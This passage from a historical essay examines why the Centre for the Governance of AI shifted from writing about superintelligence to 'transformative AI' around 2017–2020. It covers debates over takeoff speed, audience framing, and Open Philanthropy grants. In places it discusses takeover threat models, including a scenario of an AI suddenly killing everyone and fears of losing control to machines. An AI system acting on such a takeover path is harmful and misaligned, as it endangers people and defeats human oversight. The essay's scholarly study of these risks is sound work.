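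They then asked whether AGI might be an exception, and were not persuaded by two arguments that it would be. One was that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could soon become thousands. But this is true of all software. When a company releases a better audio player, users can install it on millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can magnify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it would cause one. The other argument was that AGI might create a feedback loop, but such loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world. They added that a sufficiently fast loop would feel much like a discontinuity even if every step followed smoothly from the last.

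This reasoning depends on jumps being rare, which AI Impacts itself called an open question. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* examined 50 technologies and found that big discontinuities were much more common than the 5% rate others had assumed. The sample was informal, and one example, the printing press, is marked as probably wrong. Still, whether a technology jumped depends on what people choose to measure and how they extend the earlier trend, so two careful researchers could reach quite different rates.

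Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguished a sudden emergence of AGI from an explosive aftermath, two ideas that writers often combined under the heading of fast takeoff. The *Sudden emergence* page on Issa Rice's wiki explains the first as a long period of mostly inconsequential AI systems followed by a jump to extremely capable ones. In an explosive aftermath, AI capabilities grow very rapidly once AGI exists. Either could happen without the other, and the four combinations would leave governance researchers in very different positions.

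| How AGI emerges | What follows | What this would mean for governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suddenly | Explosive growth | Little warning, then little time to respond |
| Suddenly | Slower growth | Little warning, but time to respond afterwards |
| Gradually | Explosive growth | Years of powerful AI to govern, then very rapid change |
| Gradually | Slower growth | Existing institutions have the best chance of adapting |

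The superintelligence chapter is mainly about explosive growth, and it would still be relevant if AGI emerged gradually. But gradual emergence would give researchers something else to study first. Garfinkel described such a world in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview 80,000 Hours recorded about a year before publishing it. AI systems would take over more tasks each year and gradually become more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it might already be much better than people at most of those things, and there would be many other powerful systems.

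He thought this would help with safety, because people would see relatively harmless failures before catastrophic ones. It would also give institutions time to prepare, though he admitted that time is not always enough. Governments have known about climate change for decades and have still not dealt with it adequately. They would have done even worse, he suggested, if the climate had changed completely overnight.

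### Fast growth without a jump

Even if these arguments are right, they do not show that the world will have much time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the problem to skiing down Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year, and many treaties take longer than that to negotiate.

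Christiano's definition can also count a takeoff as fast when AI develops smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and argues that AI could develop smoothly while having little effect on total output until near the end. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 while the AI-driven part grows tenfold every year. When the AI-driven part reaches 12.5, total output is 112.5. A year later, total output has doubled to 125 + 100 = 225. It had risen by only about 12.5% in the four years before that, so this counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

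If the AI-driven part grew by a factor of 2.5 each year instead, it would have to reach 200 before total output could double in a year, from 300 to 600. Total output would have almost tripled over the previous four years, from about 105 to 300, so the takeoff would count as slow. The test therefore measures how quickly AI affects the economy as much as whether AI itself advances suddenly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had argued for a fast takeoff before Bostrom's book did, rejected Christiano's account of his position in 2021. He mainly expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone, with no warning in the economic statistics, rather than world growth leaping from 3% to 3,000% a year. A colleague had earlier replied to *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* that the lack of a detailed response did not mean Yudkowsky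 and his associates had come to agree. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* concludes that the change in arguments for AI risk was only a loss of confidence in a discontinuous takeoff, not a change in basic assumptions. Changed beliefs therefore explain less than they first appear to. Researchers who came to share Christiano's view would still have expected extreme changes over a few years, with a considerable chance of even faster change. They would have had reason to study the years before AGI, but little reason to stop preparing for superintelligence.

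### What Dafoe wrote about speed

Dafoe's 2018 agenda reflects this uncertainty. He warns at the start of the technical part that one explosive moment would make research unproductive, but the warning applies only to work on the kinds and sequence of AI capabilities. Research on how to avoid a race or control a powerful system might become even more important, though there would be less time to use it.

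Dafoe listed several ways in which rapid, broad progress could happen:

- Many tasks might depend on one common ability, such as learning efficiently from few examples, so that a breakthrough there would improve performance on all of them.
- Developers might suddenly gain access to an unused reserve of computing power, data or better algorithms.
- AI systems might become good at AI research and speed up the development of their successors.
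- Investment in AI might rise dramatically.
- Training a system might cost so much more than running it that its developer could immediately run thousands of copies.

The item about copies is close to the argument AI Impacts had dismissed six months earlier, so Dafoe had not simply adopted the gradualist position. He cited Yudkowsky and Bostrom in favour of rapid progress, and Hanson, Christiano and Grace against rapid progress in one place. He observed that history supported the sceptics, since technological progress is usually gradual, uneven and spread among many organisations. If that pattern continued, some transformative capabilities would arrive far ahead of others. He gave no probability for either outcome.

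His opening example was closer to a fast takeoff. He asked readers to suppose that, a year later, a leading laboratory concluded that 6 to 24 months of intense effort would probably produce superhuman abilities in strategic areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion and perhaps AI research. He defined the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario and all other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. His choice of opening example suggests that he still took sudden change seriously.

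Dafoe's turn to present-day policy did not come from a belief that powerful AI was a long way off. He cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance of AI that was better than humans at every task within a decade, and 25% within two. He distrusted the experts' forecasting ability but thought more careful methods gave similar dates. Dafoe (2022) cited corresponding figures of 8% and 22% for broadly human-level AI, a small difference that could easily come from the surveys' wording. A person can believe that AGI may come soon and still expect it to emerge gradually.

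Dafoe's talks suggest that he held this undecided view throughout the period. In slides from about 2017 for a workshop on machine learning and security, he warned against being overconfident either that a possibility will happen or that it will not. On 25 January 2018, a month before Christiano's essay, he told a Stanford audience in *Governing the AI Revolution* (Dafoe, 2018) that existing and near-term AI could plausibly cause mass unemployment, stronger authoritarian governments and strategic instability, and that AI capabilities had no apparent ceiling. In a later talk, Dafoe (2019) still listed "Rapid and broad progress?" as the first technical question.

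These documents show that Dafoe wanted research that would be useful whether or not a jump occurred, but not that he had once been confident in one. The strongest sign of such confidence is the 2016 chapter he wrote with Bostrom and Flynn, but that chapter presents its premise as an assumption and does not require an explosive takeoff. GovAI (2018) still counted a version of the chapter among the year's academic papers, alongside the new agenda and a report on the malicious use of AI.

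### Conflicting memories

The most direct testimony about changing beliefs comes from Garfinkel's answers in a 2020 EA Forum thread, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He recalled that a few years earlier, longtermists in the effective altruism movement had generally felt that AI risk was by far the most urgent problem. They had thought AGI would more likely than not come soon, and probably suddenly. Some wondered whether students should bother with doctorates in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated.

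Garfinkel was fairly confident that average views had changed over the previous three years. People had become less inclined to expect discontinuous progress or very early AGI, their worries about AI had become more diverse, and more of them favoured a broad portfolio. He thought Christiano's essay had been influential. He admitted that he might be remembering the change as larger than it was, that his experience might be unrepresentative, and that he was hazy about what he had believed.

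Another participant, a mathematician by training who evidently knew FHI well, mostly disagreed. This person recalled that by the summer of 2017, staff at important organisations were already discussing how something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". At a meeting on AI strategy the following winter, few people seemed to expect sudden emergence or rapid takeoff. Most people who had thought about these questions in 2017 held roughly the same views in 2020. The main change was that younger researchers who tended to agree with Christiano had joined the field and become prominent.

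The participant at first linked the newcomers' opinions to their training in machine learning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in Garfinkel's thread that he and the others named had not started with that background, but had moved into machine learning because they already thought it a more promising approach to safety. The participant conceded the point. Shah also said his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's, so the thread contains two recollections of a recent change in views and one of an earlier, mostly generational change.

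Both accounts say that concerns about AI became more diverse, and both allow that newcomers contributed to this. Garfinkel suggested that people with less pessimistic views had joined the community and influenced it. The accounts differ mainly over how many people changed their minds and when. Neither gives a number, and both describe a movement of thousands of people, whereas GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018. The participant remembered an "arguably extreme" range of opinion about AI risk within FHI alone, so the average view in the movement is a poor guide to what any one researcher there believed.

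Dafoe finished the first draft of his agenda in July 2017, seven months before the essays by Christiano and Grace, so they cannot have prompted him to write it. He cited both essays in the version he issued in August 2018, and they may have influenced his revisions, but he did not mark which passages were new. Karnofsky had introduced the term "transformative AI" in May 2016.

If a loss of confidence in a jump caused the broadening, most of that loss probably happened by mid-2017. The participant's memory fits that date better than Garfinkel's does. Arguments against a jump were already available. Hanson had been disputing a sudden takeoff with Yudkowsky since 2008, and Garfinkel remarked that Christiano's essay could have been written in the mid-2000s. A change in beliefs between 2017 and 2020 could still help explain why so little of the group's work in 2019 and 2020 was about superintelligence,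 even if it does not explain the agenda.

New people could have produced the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Garfinkel, Cihon and O'Keefe led much of the work on open policy questions, and none of them co-wrote the superintelligence chapter. Drafts and correspondence from 2016 and 2017 would help separate these possibilities. If Dafoe's early drafts treated a jump as likely and later ones did not, changed beliefs would be a much stronger explanation for the broadening. If he was just as uncertain in 2016, it probably had more to do with new colleagues or a judgement about where research would be useful.

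### Justification drift

Two years before the thread, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) warned an effective altruism conference in London about a related problem, "justification drift". If people remain just as interested in AI while their reasons keep changing, they may be reasoning towards a conclusion they already want. He compared this drift to a warning light on a car's dashboard, which is a reason to check the engine but not proof that anything is wrong.

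He had grounds for concern. In the same talk he argued that the standard disaster scenario relied on a massive jump in a single system's capabilities, and that it was unclear why anyone should expect one. He also found that two other reasons to work on AI, political instability and decisions that might become permanent, were not well developed. Nobody had done enough research to know whether AI would be destabilising. Few political decisions had lasted for centuries, and people at the time could rarely have predicted which ones would turn out well.

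Gradual progress can weaken the case for early work. Garfinkel asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the industrial revolution go better in the long run, and could not think of much. In the 2020 thread he agreed that the comparison fits less well the more sudden the takeoff is, because anyone who influenced the first dominant AI system could affect everything that followed. Researchers who stopped expecting a sudden jump therefore had a wider range of subjects to study, but they lost one of their best reasons for thinking that their work would have lasting effects.

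GovAI's history fits the pattern Garfinkel described, at least on the surface. The group kept studying AI governance while its emphasis moved from a single superintelligence to war, repression, inequality and competition. The newer arguments were also less developed than those they partly replaced. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that many amounted to a couple of blog posts from the past year, and that he would not want millions of dollars or large numbers of careers to depend on them.

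There is also the innocent explanation that people often have several reasons for a belief, so losing one may not change the conclusion. Garfinkel estimated in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. When so few people work on a problem, even a weak argument may justify adding a few more. By 2020 he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. He knew this was low for the field, but he still considered AI governance a high priority.

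One test for drift is whether a change of reasons changed anything else. Adamczewski argued that safety researchers should say which risks motivate them, because the answer affects which work is most valuable. GovAI's change of reasons does seem to have affected its work, since it took up subjects that made more sense if progress was gradual. A more demanding test is whether anyone left the field, or recommended spending less on it, after losing confidence in the original argument. Garfinkel came close in the interview, where he worried that effective altruists were urging people to leave other good careers for AI before anyone had analysed the arguments properly.

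### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Later events can show who was right about takeoff, but not what Dafoe or his colleagues believed in 2018. So far, these events count against the strongest form of sudden emergence, because AI systems have been very consequential before any undisputed AGI, and different abilities have improved at very different rates.

The group's broader subject matter is weak evidence that its members had stopped expecting an intelligence explosion, because someone can expect one and still want research on a wide range of problems. For example, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They concluded that people should prepare for many problems besides alignment, including new weapons, concentrated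 power and the moral status of digital minds.

AI agents are doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, which is necessary for such an explosion but does not show that one has begun. In a feedback loop, each generation of AI has to speed up the development of the next. If improvements also become harder to find, AI could take over much of the work while progress continued at its old pace. The rate of progress is therefore better evidence than the share of the work that AI does. AI Impacts listed findings that would make the argument for an explosion strong, including quantitative models of the loop that pointed to very fast growth.

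Christiano's test cannot be applied yet, because world output has not doubled within four years. If AI research accelerates sharply while most of the economy carries on as before, output could double within one year before it has ever doubled within four. The takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's definition, even if powerful AI had been in use for years beforehand.

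## Did the group want credibility with policymakers?

The group's researchers could also have still expected superintelligence and talked about it less, which might have made officials who found the idea strange more willing to listen. But people change their wording for several reasons, only some of them dishonest.

### Translation, weaker premises and concealment

Translation means making the same claim in terms that fewer people dispute, such as writing "high-level machine intelligence" instead of "human-level AI" while keeping the same threshold. A weaker premise is a claim that needs less to be true. For example, "AI could upset the balance of power" would be true if superintelligence arrived, but also if better sensors made nuclear submarines easy to find. Concealment means hiding a claim that one still holds and relies on.

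If the group translated its argument into new terms, a later text should make the same argument as an earlier one with only the term replaced. If it adopted a weaker premise, the new argument should still work even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Concealment is harder to establish, because the same people would have to give superintelligence as a main reason among themselves, leave it out or deny it in public, and recommend policies that make little sense without it.

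Whether a researcher can honestly leave out superintelligence when defending a policy depends on what the policy would do. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of superintelligence by some date and a 40% chance of radical change from AI of any kind, including superintelligence. If the policy would help with any such change, the researcher can honestly defend it without mentioning superintelligence. If it would help only with superintelligence, an official who hears only about radical change will think it four times as likely to be useful as it is.

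None of this establishes the group's motive. People can adopt a weaker premise because they doubt the stronger one or expect their audience to reject it.

### "Let's forget about superintelligence"

The best-known example comes from *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview that 80,000 Hours published on 18 May 2018. Dafoe refers to "2017 AI" as current, so the interview was probably recorded in 2017. Robert Wiblin asked what he would say to people who thought superintelligence was far away or not very dangerous. Dafoe answered, "Let's forget about superintelligence," and proposed talking about transformative AI instead.

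He then gave two different replies. The first was that anyone who cannot confidently rule out a large risk should put some effort into it, even if it is decades away. This is close to translation, since the thing the sceptics expect in the distant future has hardly changed except in name. For his second reply he asked listeners to suppose that chips and algorithms stopped improving, and that people merely collected more data, built more sensors and installed more computers. He thought four severe dangers could still follow:

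- Work: applying existing AI throughout industry could greatly increase unemployment and inequality.
- Trade: an AI service costs little to extend to another customer, and each customer supplies data that improves it, so rivals struggle to catch up with the leader. Governments might turn away from free trade to build national champions, as they once did with oil and aircraft companies.
- Repression: cameras could identify people by their faces or the way they walk, and armed robots might fire on crowds when soldiers would refuse.
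- Nuclear stability: satellite images and undersea sensors might reveal most missile submarines and mobile launchers, the hardest parts of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. Hypersonic missiles would also leave leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate.

The second reply rests on a weaker premise, since all four dangers would matter even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. None of them is a renamed version of the fear of losing control to a machine, and Dafoe was not hiding that fear. He added that superhuman AI was "not improbable" and argued that it might come quickly. One of his examples was the Atari game Frostbite, which AI systems played far worse than people from 2013 until the middle of 2015. Someone extending that trend might have expected them to reach human level between 2050 and 2100, but they passed it by the end of 2015. He also thought that a developer could reuse the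 computers that had trained the first AGI to run perhaps ten million copies of it.

A conclusion can be doubtful even when its premise assumes little. By August 2026, systems far more capable than those of 2017 had not caused widespread job losses, so mass unemployment from 2017's technology alone now looks unlikely. The danger of surveillance was less speculative because, as Wiblin remarked, people already carried location detectors in their pockets.

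Later in the interview, Dafoe spoke more directly about credibility. He thought students could study transformative AI at ordinary universities if they could "get the framing right", so that the subject fitted "an existing scholarly vocabulary". They might present it as a case of dual-use technology, for example, or of industrial policy. He was advising students to deliberately recast the subject in familiar terms, but he did so on a public podcast, and he wanted to reassure potential supervisors, not ministers. He had some reason to expect resistance. He told a story of a doctoral student and supervisor who met at a conference on AI safety. Neither had realised that the other was interested in it.

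Dafoe also had a reason to choose his words carefully that had nothing to do with his own standing. He believed that careless talk of an arms race could help start one. Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world had alarmed security experts, although he apparently made it off the cuff while discussing children's science projects. Dafoe preferred how Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had described the coordination problem, because it was not inflammatory. Someone with this worry would hesitate to tell generals that the first country to build a superintelligence might dominate the world, even if they were ready to believe it.

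### Three titles for one chapter

Bostrom and colleagues revised the superintelligence chapter over two years, which allows a closer comparison. In version 3.4, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) began their abstract by stating that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". In version 4.3, renamed *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom and colleagues began by considering "the speculative prospect of superintelligent AI". A footnote in that version gives the chapter's previous title as *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*.

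The chapter's title probably changed for the last time in mid-2018. The page for Dafoe's interview, published in May, still listed the chapter under its 2016 title, but his agenda of 27 August cites it under the final one. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* dates the revised text to late 2018, though that may just be when a new copy went online.

The authors had earlier called the arrival of superintelligence plausible, if only in passing, but in 2018 they asked readers to suppose it. They were asserting less, though they need not have changed their minds, since an event can be both speculative and plausible. They clearly had doubtful readers in mind, because they put the widely accepted idea of AI as a general purpose technology first and wrote that people "still viewed" superintelligence as more controversial.

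The new caution may have had causes other than a wish to please officials. The authors thank several anonymous reviewers, any of whom might have objected that the paper called something plausible without defending the claim. The writer of the online notes wondered whether feedback had led the authors to explain their "vector field" method at greater length. Other revisions, such as expanding one recommendation about responsibility and wisdom into three, had no obvious connection with credibility. The reviewers' reports would be the best evidence of why the abstract changed.

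The titles are strong evidence against concealment. All three contain "superintelligence" or "superintelligent", and the authors gave the last one to Oxford University Press. GovAI's website also lists Bostrom and colleagues' work under that title.

### What different audiences read

Dafoe changed the order of his material to suit his listeners, and with academics he covered dangers they would find easier to accept before he raised superhuman AI. In 2017 he told effective altruists that superhuman AI would probably arrive within several decades and could pose existential risks. His slides for machine-learning researchers from about the same time began with the safety and fairness of existing systems, then listed extreme challenges from near-term AI, much as in the interview. AGI came only later, with the problem of what to do if a breakthrough happened tomorrow. Another slide warned against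 assuming that people who study a risk must think it probable. Dafoe also put existing technology first at Stanford in January 2018.

The group was frank with the public in its 2018 opinion survey. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 Americans about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. A note in *High-level machine intelligence*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this part of the survey, explains that many people would call this human-level AI. The change of term therefore kept the meaning and did not soften the questions. Respondents could answer that the technology's effects would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and 12% did.

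The same report ends with a much milder description of the organisation. In it, the Center for the Governance of AI presented itself as studying transformative AI and advising governments, and mentioned events involving the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress. Its examples of foundational research include "identifying distinctive features of the transition to transformative AI and corresponding policy considerations", which almost certainly refers to the superintelligence chapter. Bostrom and colleagues had described their work in nearly the same words in their 2016 abstract, except that the transition was to "a machine intelligence era".

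This is the clearest case of relabelling in the group's texts. The new description is true, because superintelligence would be transformative, but a reader would not guess from it that the research assumes machines far more capable than people.

| Text | Main audience | Term for very advanced AI | Worst outcome named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dafoe's talk, 2017 | Effective altruists | Superhuman AI | Existential risk |
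| Dafoe's slides, about 2017 | Machine-learning researchers | AGI, high-level machine intelligence | Human extinction, in a chart of expert opinion |
| Dafoe's agenda, 2018 | Scholars, policymakers and philanthropists | Transformative AI, superintelligence | Human extinction |
| Survey of Americans, 2019 | The public | High-level machine intelligence | Human extinction, as an example in one answer |
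| Description of GovAI, 2019 | The public and officials | Transformative AI | None, only "risks" |
| Dafoe's essay, 2020 | Longtermists | Superintelligence | Existential risk |

The group's less formal appearances were also fairly mild. Superintelligence wasn't relevant to the 2020 newspaper article on contact-tracing apps. In Big Think's *How will we govern super-powerful AI?*, a video for a general audience, Dafoe talks about better medicine and transport and less poverty if people govern AI well. He also says that AI could eventually extend human intelligence "beyond our imagination", which describes superintelligence without using the word.

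Slides from a 2019 talk are harder to classify. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe headed three slides "TAI" and another "Political Challenges from (Near-Term) AI". The word "superintelligence" appears only in a principle he quoted to introduce the Windfall Clause. But he also included a slide titled "Scientific Conservatism and Policy Conservatism", about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi thought there was a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and considered it conservative to play the possibility down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Someone who wanted to protect his reputation by avoiding improbable dangers would be unlikely to include this story.

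### The charge of strategic messaging

Scholars of the wider movement have made a stronger accusation. In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman argued that effective altruism had always talked about global poverty to newcomers and the public, while its committed members discussed AI and existential risk. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a close community sustained by online forums, career advice, forecasting and prizes. Its members, they wrote, carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. If these scholars are right, an official may consult several experts who seem independent but share assumptions that none of them mentions.

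One version of this charge is that GovAI let policymakers misunderstand it without lying to them. An official might read the 2019 description and then hear a researcher recommend safety standards. The official would learn that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution and picture something like electricity, while the researcher also had human extinction in mind. Open Philanthropy had found that people often took "transformative AI" too mildly, so researchers who kept using the term without explaining it would share the blame for the misunderstanding. They would also benefit, because they could keep the official's respect without having to defend their most disputed belief.

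Dafoe's agenda is the best evidence against the idea that the group wanted credibility with policymakers. He opened the preface by declaring a focus on extreme risks, and he named policymakers among his intended readers. He explained that such risks are often more urgent to anticipate and that markets are less likely to deal with them, but added that focusing on them did not mean he thought them highly probable. The introduction begins by stating that AI is likely to become superhuman at most important tasks this century, and it later includes extinction in a list of catastrophic risks. A critic could point out that the abstract lists unemployment, inequality, totalitarianism and strategic instability, but not extinction.

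The 2020 essay is just as open. Dafoe wrote that superintelligence could pose a threat that "dwarfs" humanity's other risks, and acknowledged that many critics thought this view relied on overly strong assumptions. The essay is weaker evidence on this point because he was writing mainly for longtermists, and frankness within the movement is consistent with Gleiberman's argument.

The group's policy proposals are a better test. Cihon's safety standards and the research on privacy and software flaws would be useful even without superintelligence, and the stated reasons are enough to justify them. The Windfall Clause depends on an extreme future, but O'Keefe and his colleagues said so and quoted the superintelligence chapter at length. An official who accepted any of these proposals for the stated reasons would not have been tricked into serving a hidden purpose.

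Concealment is therefore a poor description of what the group did, although its public account of itself left out something an official would have wanted to know. There is a better case that the group had a milder wish for credibility. Dafoe told students to fit their work into accepted categories, and in his agenda he defended a broad definition partly because it would let researchers join a wider conversation. Neither passage is specifically about officials. Responses to government consultations from 2018 to 2020 would be better evidence if they could be compared with the same researchers' internal notes, especially notes on which words to avoid.

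### Was the word ever so costly?

People who used the term "superintelligence" lost some respect by doing so. In *Tomorrow comes today*, the computer scientist Bryson complained of "alarmist sentiments" about AI that had little bearing on its actual risks. Bryson had recently submitted evidence to the House of Lords, so members of Parliament were hearing this view as well as Bostrom's.

The word "superintelligence" did not keep Bostrom out of Parliament. According to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, he and Bryson spoke at a meeting of parliamentary groups in July 2017 on how to make AI safe for humans. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists him as one of three witnesses for the first eight questions of the Lords inquiry. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom recalled that one aim of *Superintelligence*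 was to draw attention to an existential risk that people should take seriously. The book probably did more to get him invited than a more cautious one would have.

According to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on the Lords report, Bostrom did not go into the risks when he appeared before the committee as a witness, although FHI's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety. He may have held back, or the peers may have asked about other things.

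Ordinary Americans did not find very capable machines far-fetched. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method of an earlier survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061, though the researchers' survey used a stricter definition. Zhang and Dafoe also found that a message about AI's threat to humanity had no detectable effect on people's views on military spending and cooperation with China. These results suggest that the resistance came more from experts than from voters, though neither shows how an official would have reacted to the word "superintelligence".

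By 2025 campaigners were using the word "superintelligence" to attract support. That October the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

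This shows that the word's effect on credibility depended on when it was used, and that a group planning for the long term had reason to keep using it. It does not show that the group was wrong to be careful in 2018. Politicians in 2026 had watched AI systems do things that few of them would have believed eight years earlier, so the word required much less imagination from them.

The older term also has a practical advantage for drafting a bill like this one. Legislators who want to ban a technology before it exists have to describe what it can do, so they could hardly ban "transformative AI" if they defined it by its effects. "Superintelligence" at least describes an ability, though Reason's headline objection was that the bill's definition would cover existing systems. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which lawmakers could define by an activity instead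 of a level of intelligence.

Bostrom continued to use the word "superintelligence". In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people should want the technology to arrive, weighing the chance that it would greatly lengthen their lives against the chance that it would kill them. He sets aside more exotic considerations and concentrates on people who are already alive. In 2018 Dafoe had tried to persuade sceptics by assuming less about the technology. Bostrom instead assumes less about ethics while still positing a superintelligent machine, so a reader can follow his argument without caring about the distant future.

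## Did funders drive the change?

The group had to consider its donors as well as policymakers. Its most important donor, Open Philanthropy, had introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, a year before it began paying for Dafoe's research. The researchers may have adopted the term because Open Philanthropy was funding them. The public record shows that Open Philanthropy and FHI were close, but it contains no sign that Open Philanthropy asked anyone at FHI to stop writing about superintelligence.

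### Four ways money could matter

A funder can affect what researchers write without telling them what to write. Each of the following mechanisms would leave different evidence:

- Direct pressure: the funder makes its money depend on what the researchers say, openly or by hints. Grant documents or letters should then contain conditions, the researchers should use the funder's wording even where they would have preferred their own, and work the funder dislikes should stop.
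- Selection: the funder supports people who already agree with it. Their views should then be older than their grants, and the group's output should change mainly because new people join.
- Anticipation: researchers guess what the funder will like and adjust their work unasked. Changes should then follow the funder's public statements, and should be greatest among the people who most need its money.
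- A shared circle: the funder and the researchers have the same friends, advisers and critics. Ideas should then travel both ways, sometimes reaching the funder from the researchers.

Funding can change a group's focus considerably by changing who is hired, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers are evenly split between studying superintelligence and studying transformative AI, and a grant pays for six more, five of whom prefer transformative AI. The share of the group favoring transformative AI rises from 50% to about 63%. GovAI was growing fast enough for this to matter. It had five full-time researchers in 2018, and its 2019 report listed a core team of seven, which grew to nine in its report for 2020.

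### The grant record

The table covers 2016 to 2021. The amounts and purposes of Open Philanthropy's grants come from its own pages, chiefly its list of grants to FHI, and from the pages of its partner foundation, Good Ventures. The months of two small grants in late 2021 come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The names of the other funders come from the group's acknowledgements, which do not give amounts.

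| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | September 2016 | $115,652 | Hiring a biosecurity researcher |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | Financial reserves and junior staff |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI risk, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | By October 2020 | $939,263 | New doctoral positions |
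| Open Philanthropy | FHI | Between 2018 and 2021 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2021 | $3,121,861 | Programmes for early-career researchers |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | August 2021 | $30,000 | Survey of economists about future growth |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | November 2021 | $400,000 | Administration |
| Open Philanthropy | Yale, for Dafoe | 2017 | $299,320 | Two research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary and move to Oxford |
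| Open Philanthropy | Oxford, for Dafoe | 2018 | $429,770 | Research on the global politics of advanced AI |
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | May 2020 | $450,000 | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher |
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Research and training for people entering the field |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence chapter; GovAI | Thanked in 2018, 2019 and 2020 | Not stated | Partial support for the chapter; general thanks from GovAI |
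| European Research Council | Superintelligence chapter; GovAI | Thanked in 2018 and 2020 | Not stated | Partial support for the chapter; general thanks from GovAI |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | GovAI | Thanked in 2019 | Not stated | General thanks |

The grants to FHI total about $20 million, and those made specifically to Dafoe and GovAI total about $3.7 million. More than two-thirds of the $3.7 million arrived in December 2021, after the group had left Oxford, so that money cannot have caused a change that took place between 2018 and 2020. Before December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given a little under $1.2 million directly for the group's work.

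GovAI also received money through FHI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the grant page for the July 2018 award, lists hiring and keeping staff for the Governance of AI Program among the award's largest components and says the 2017 grant also helped pay for the program. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, Luke Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of the 2018 award supported AI governance. By his guess, that support was less than about $4.3 million, which could still be several times what GovAI received directly in those years.

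FHI quickly came to depend on this one funder. Open Philanthropy (2017), the write-up of the March 2017 grant, puts the institute's annual spending at about £1 million, mostly paid for by academic grants. The 2018 award was worth up to £13.4 million over three years, or almost £4.5 million a year. Anyone planning a career at FHI would have known that this funder's opinion mattered.

The one published condition on the 2018 award was that FHI would receive some of the money only if it succeeded in hiring. This gave the funder no say over vocabulary, though it did tie the money to the choice of new staff. The 2017 grant gave FHI some independence, because £1 million of it went into unrestricted reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million. FHI could then offer jobs without waiting to hear about its next grant.

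The other funders were not all independent of Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for research proposals and later gave the institute $250,000 over two years in general support. Some of the institute's money for the superintelligence chapter may therefore have come from Open Philanthropy. The clearest example of an independent funder is the European Research Council, the European Union's public funder of academic research.

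### Acknowledgements and shared documents

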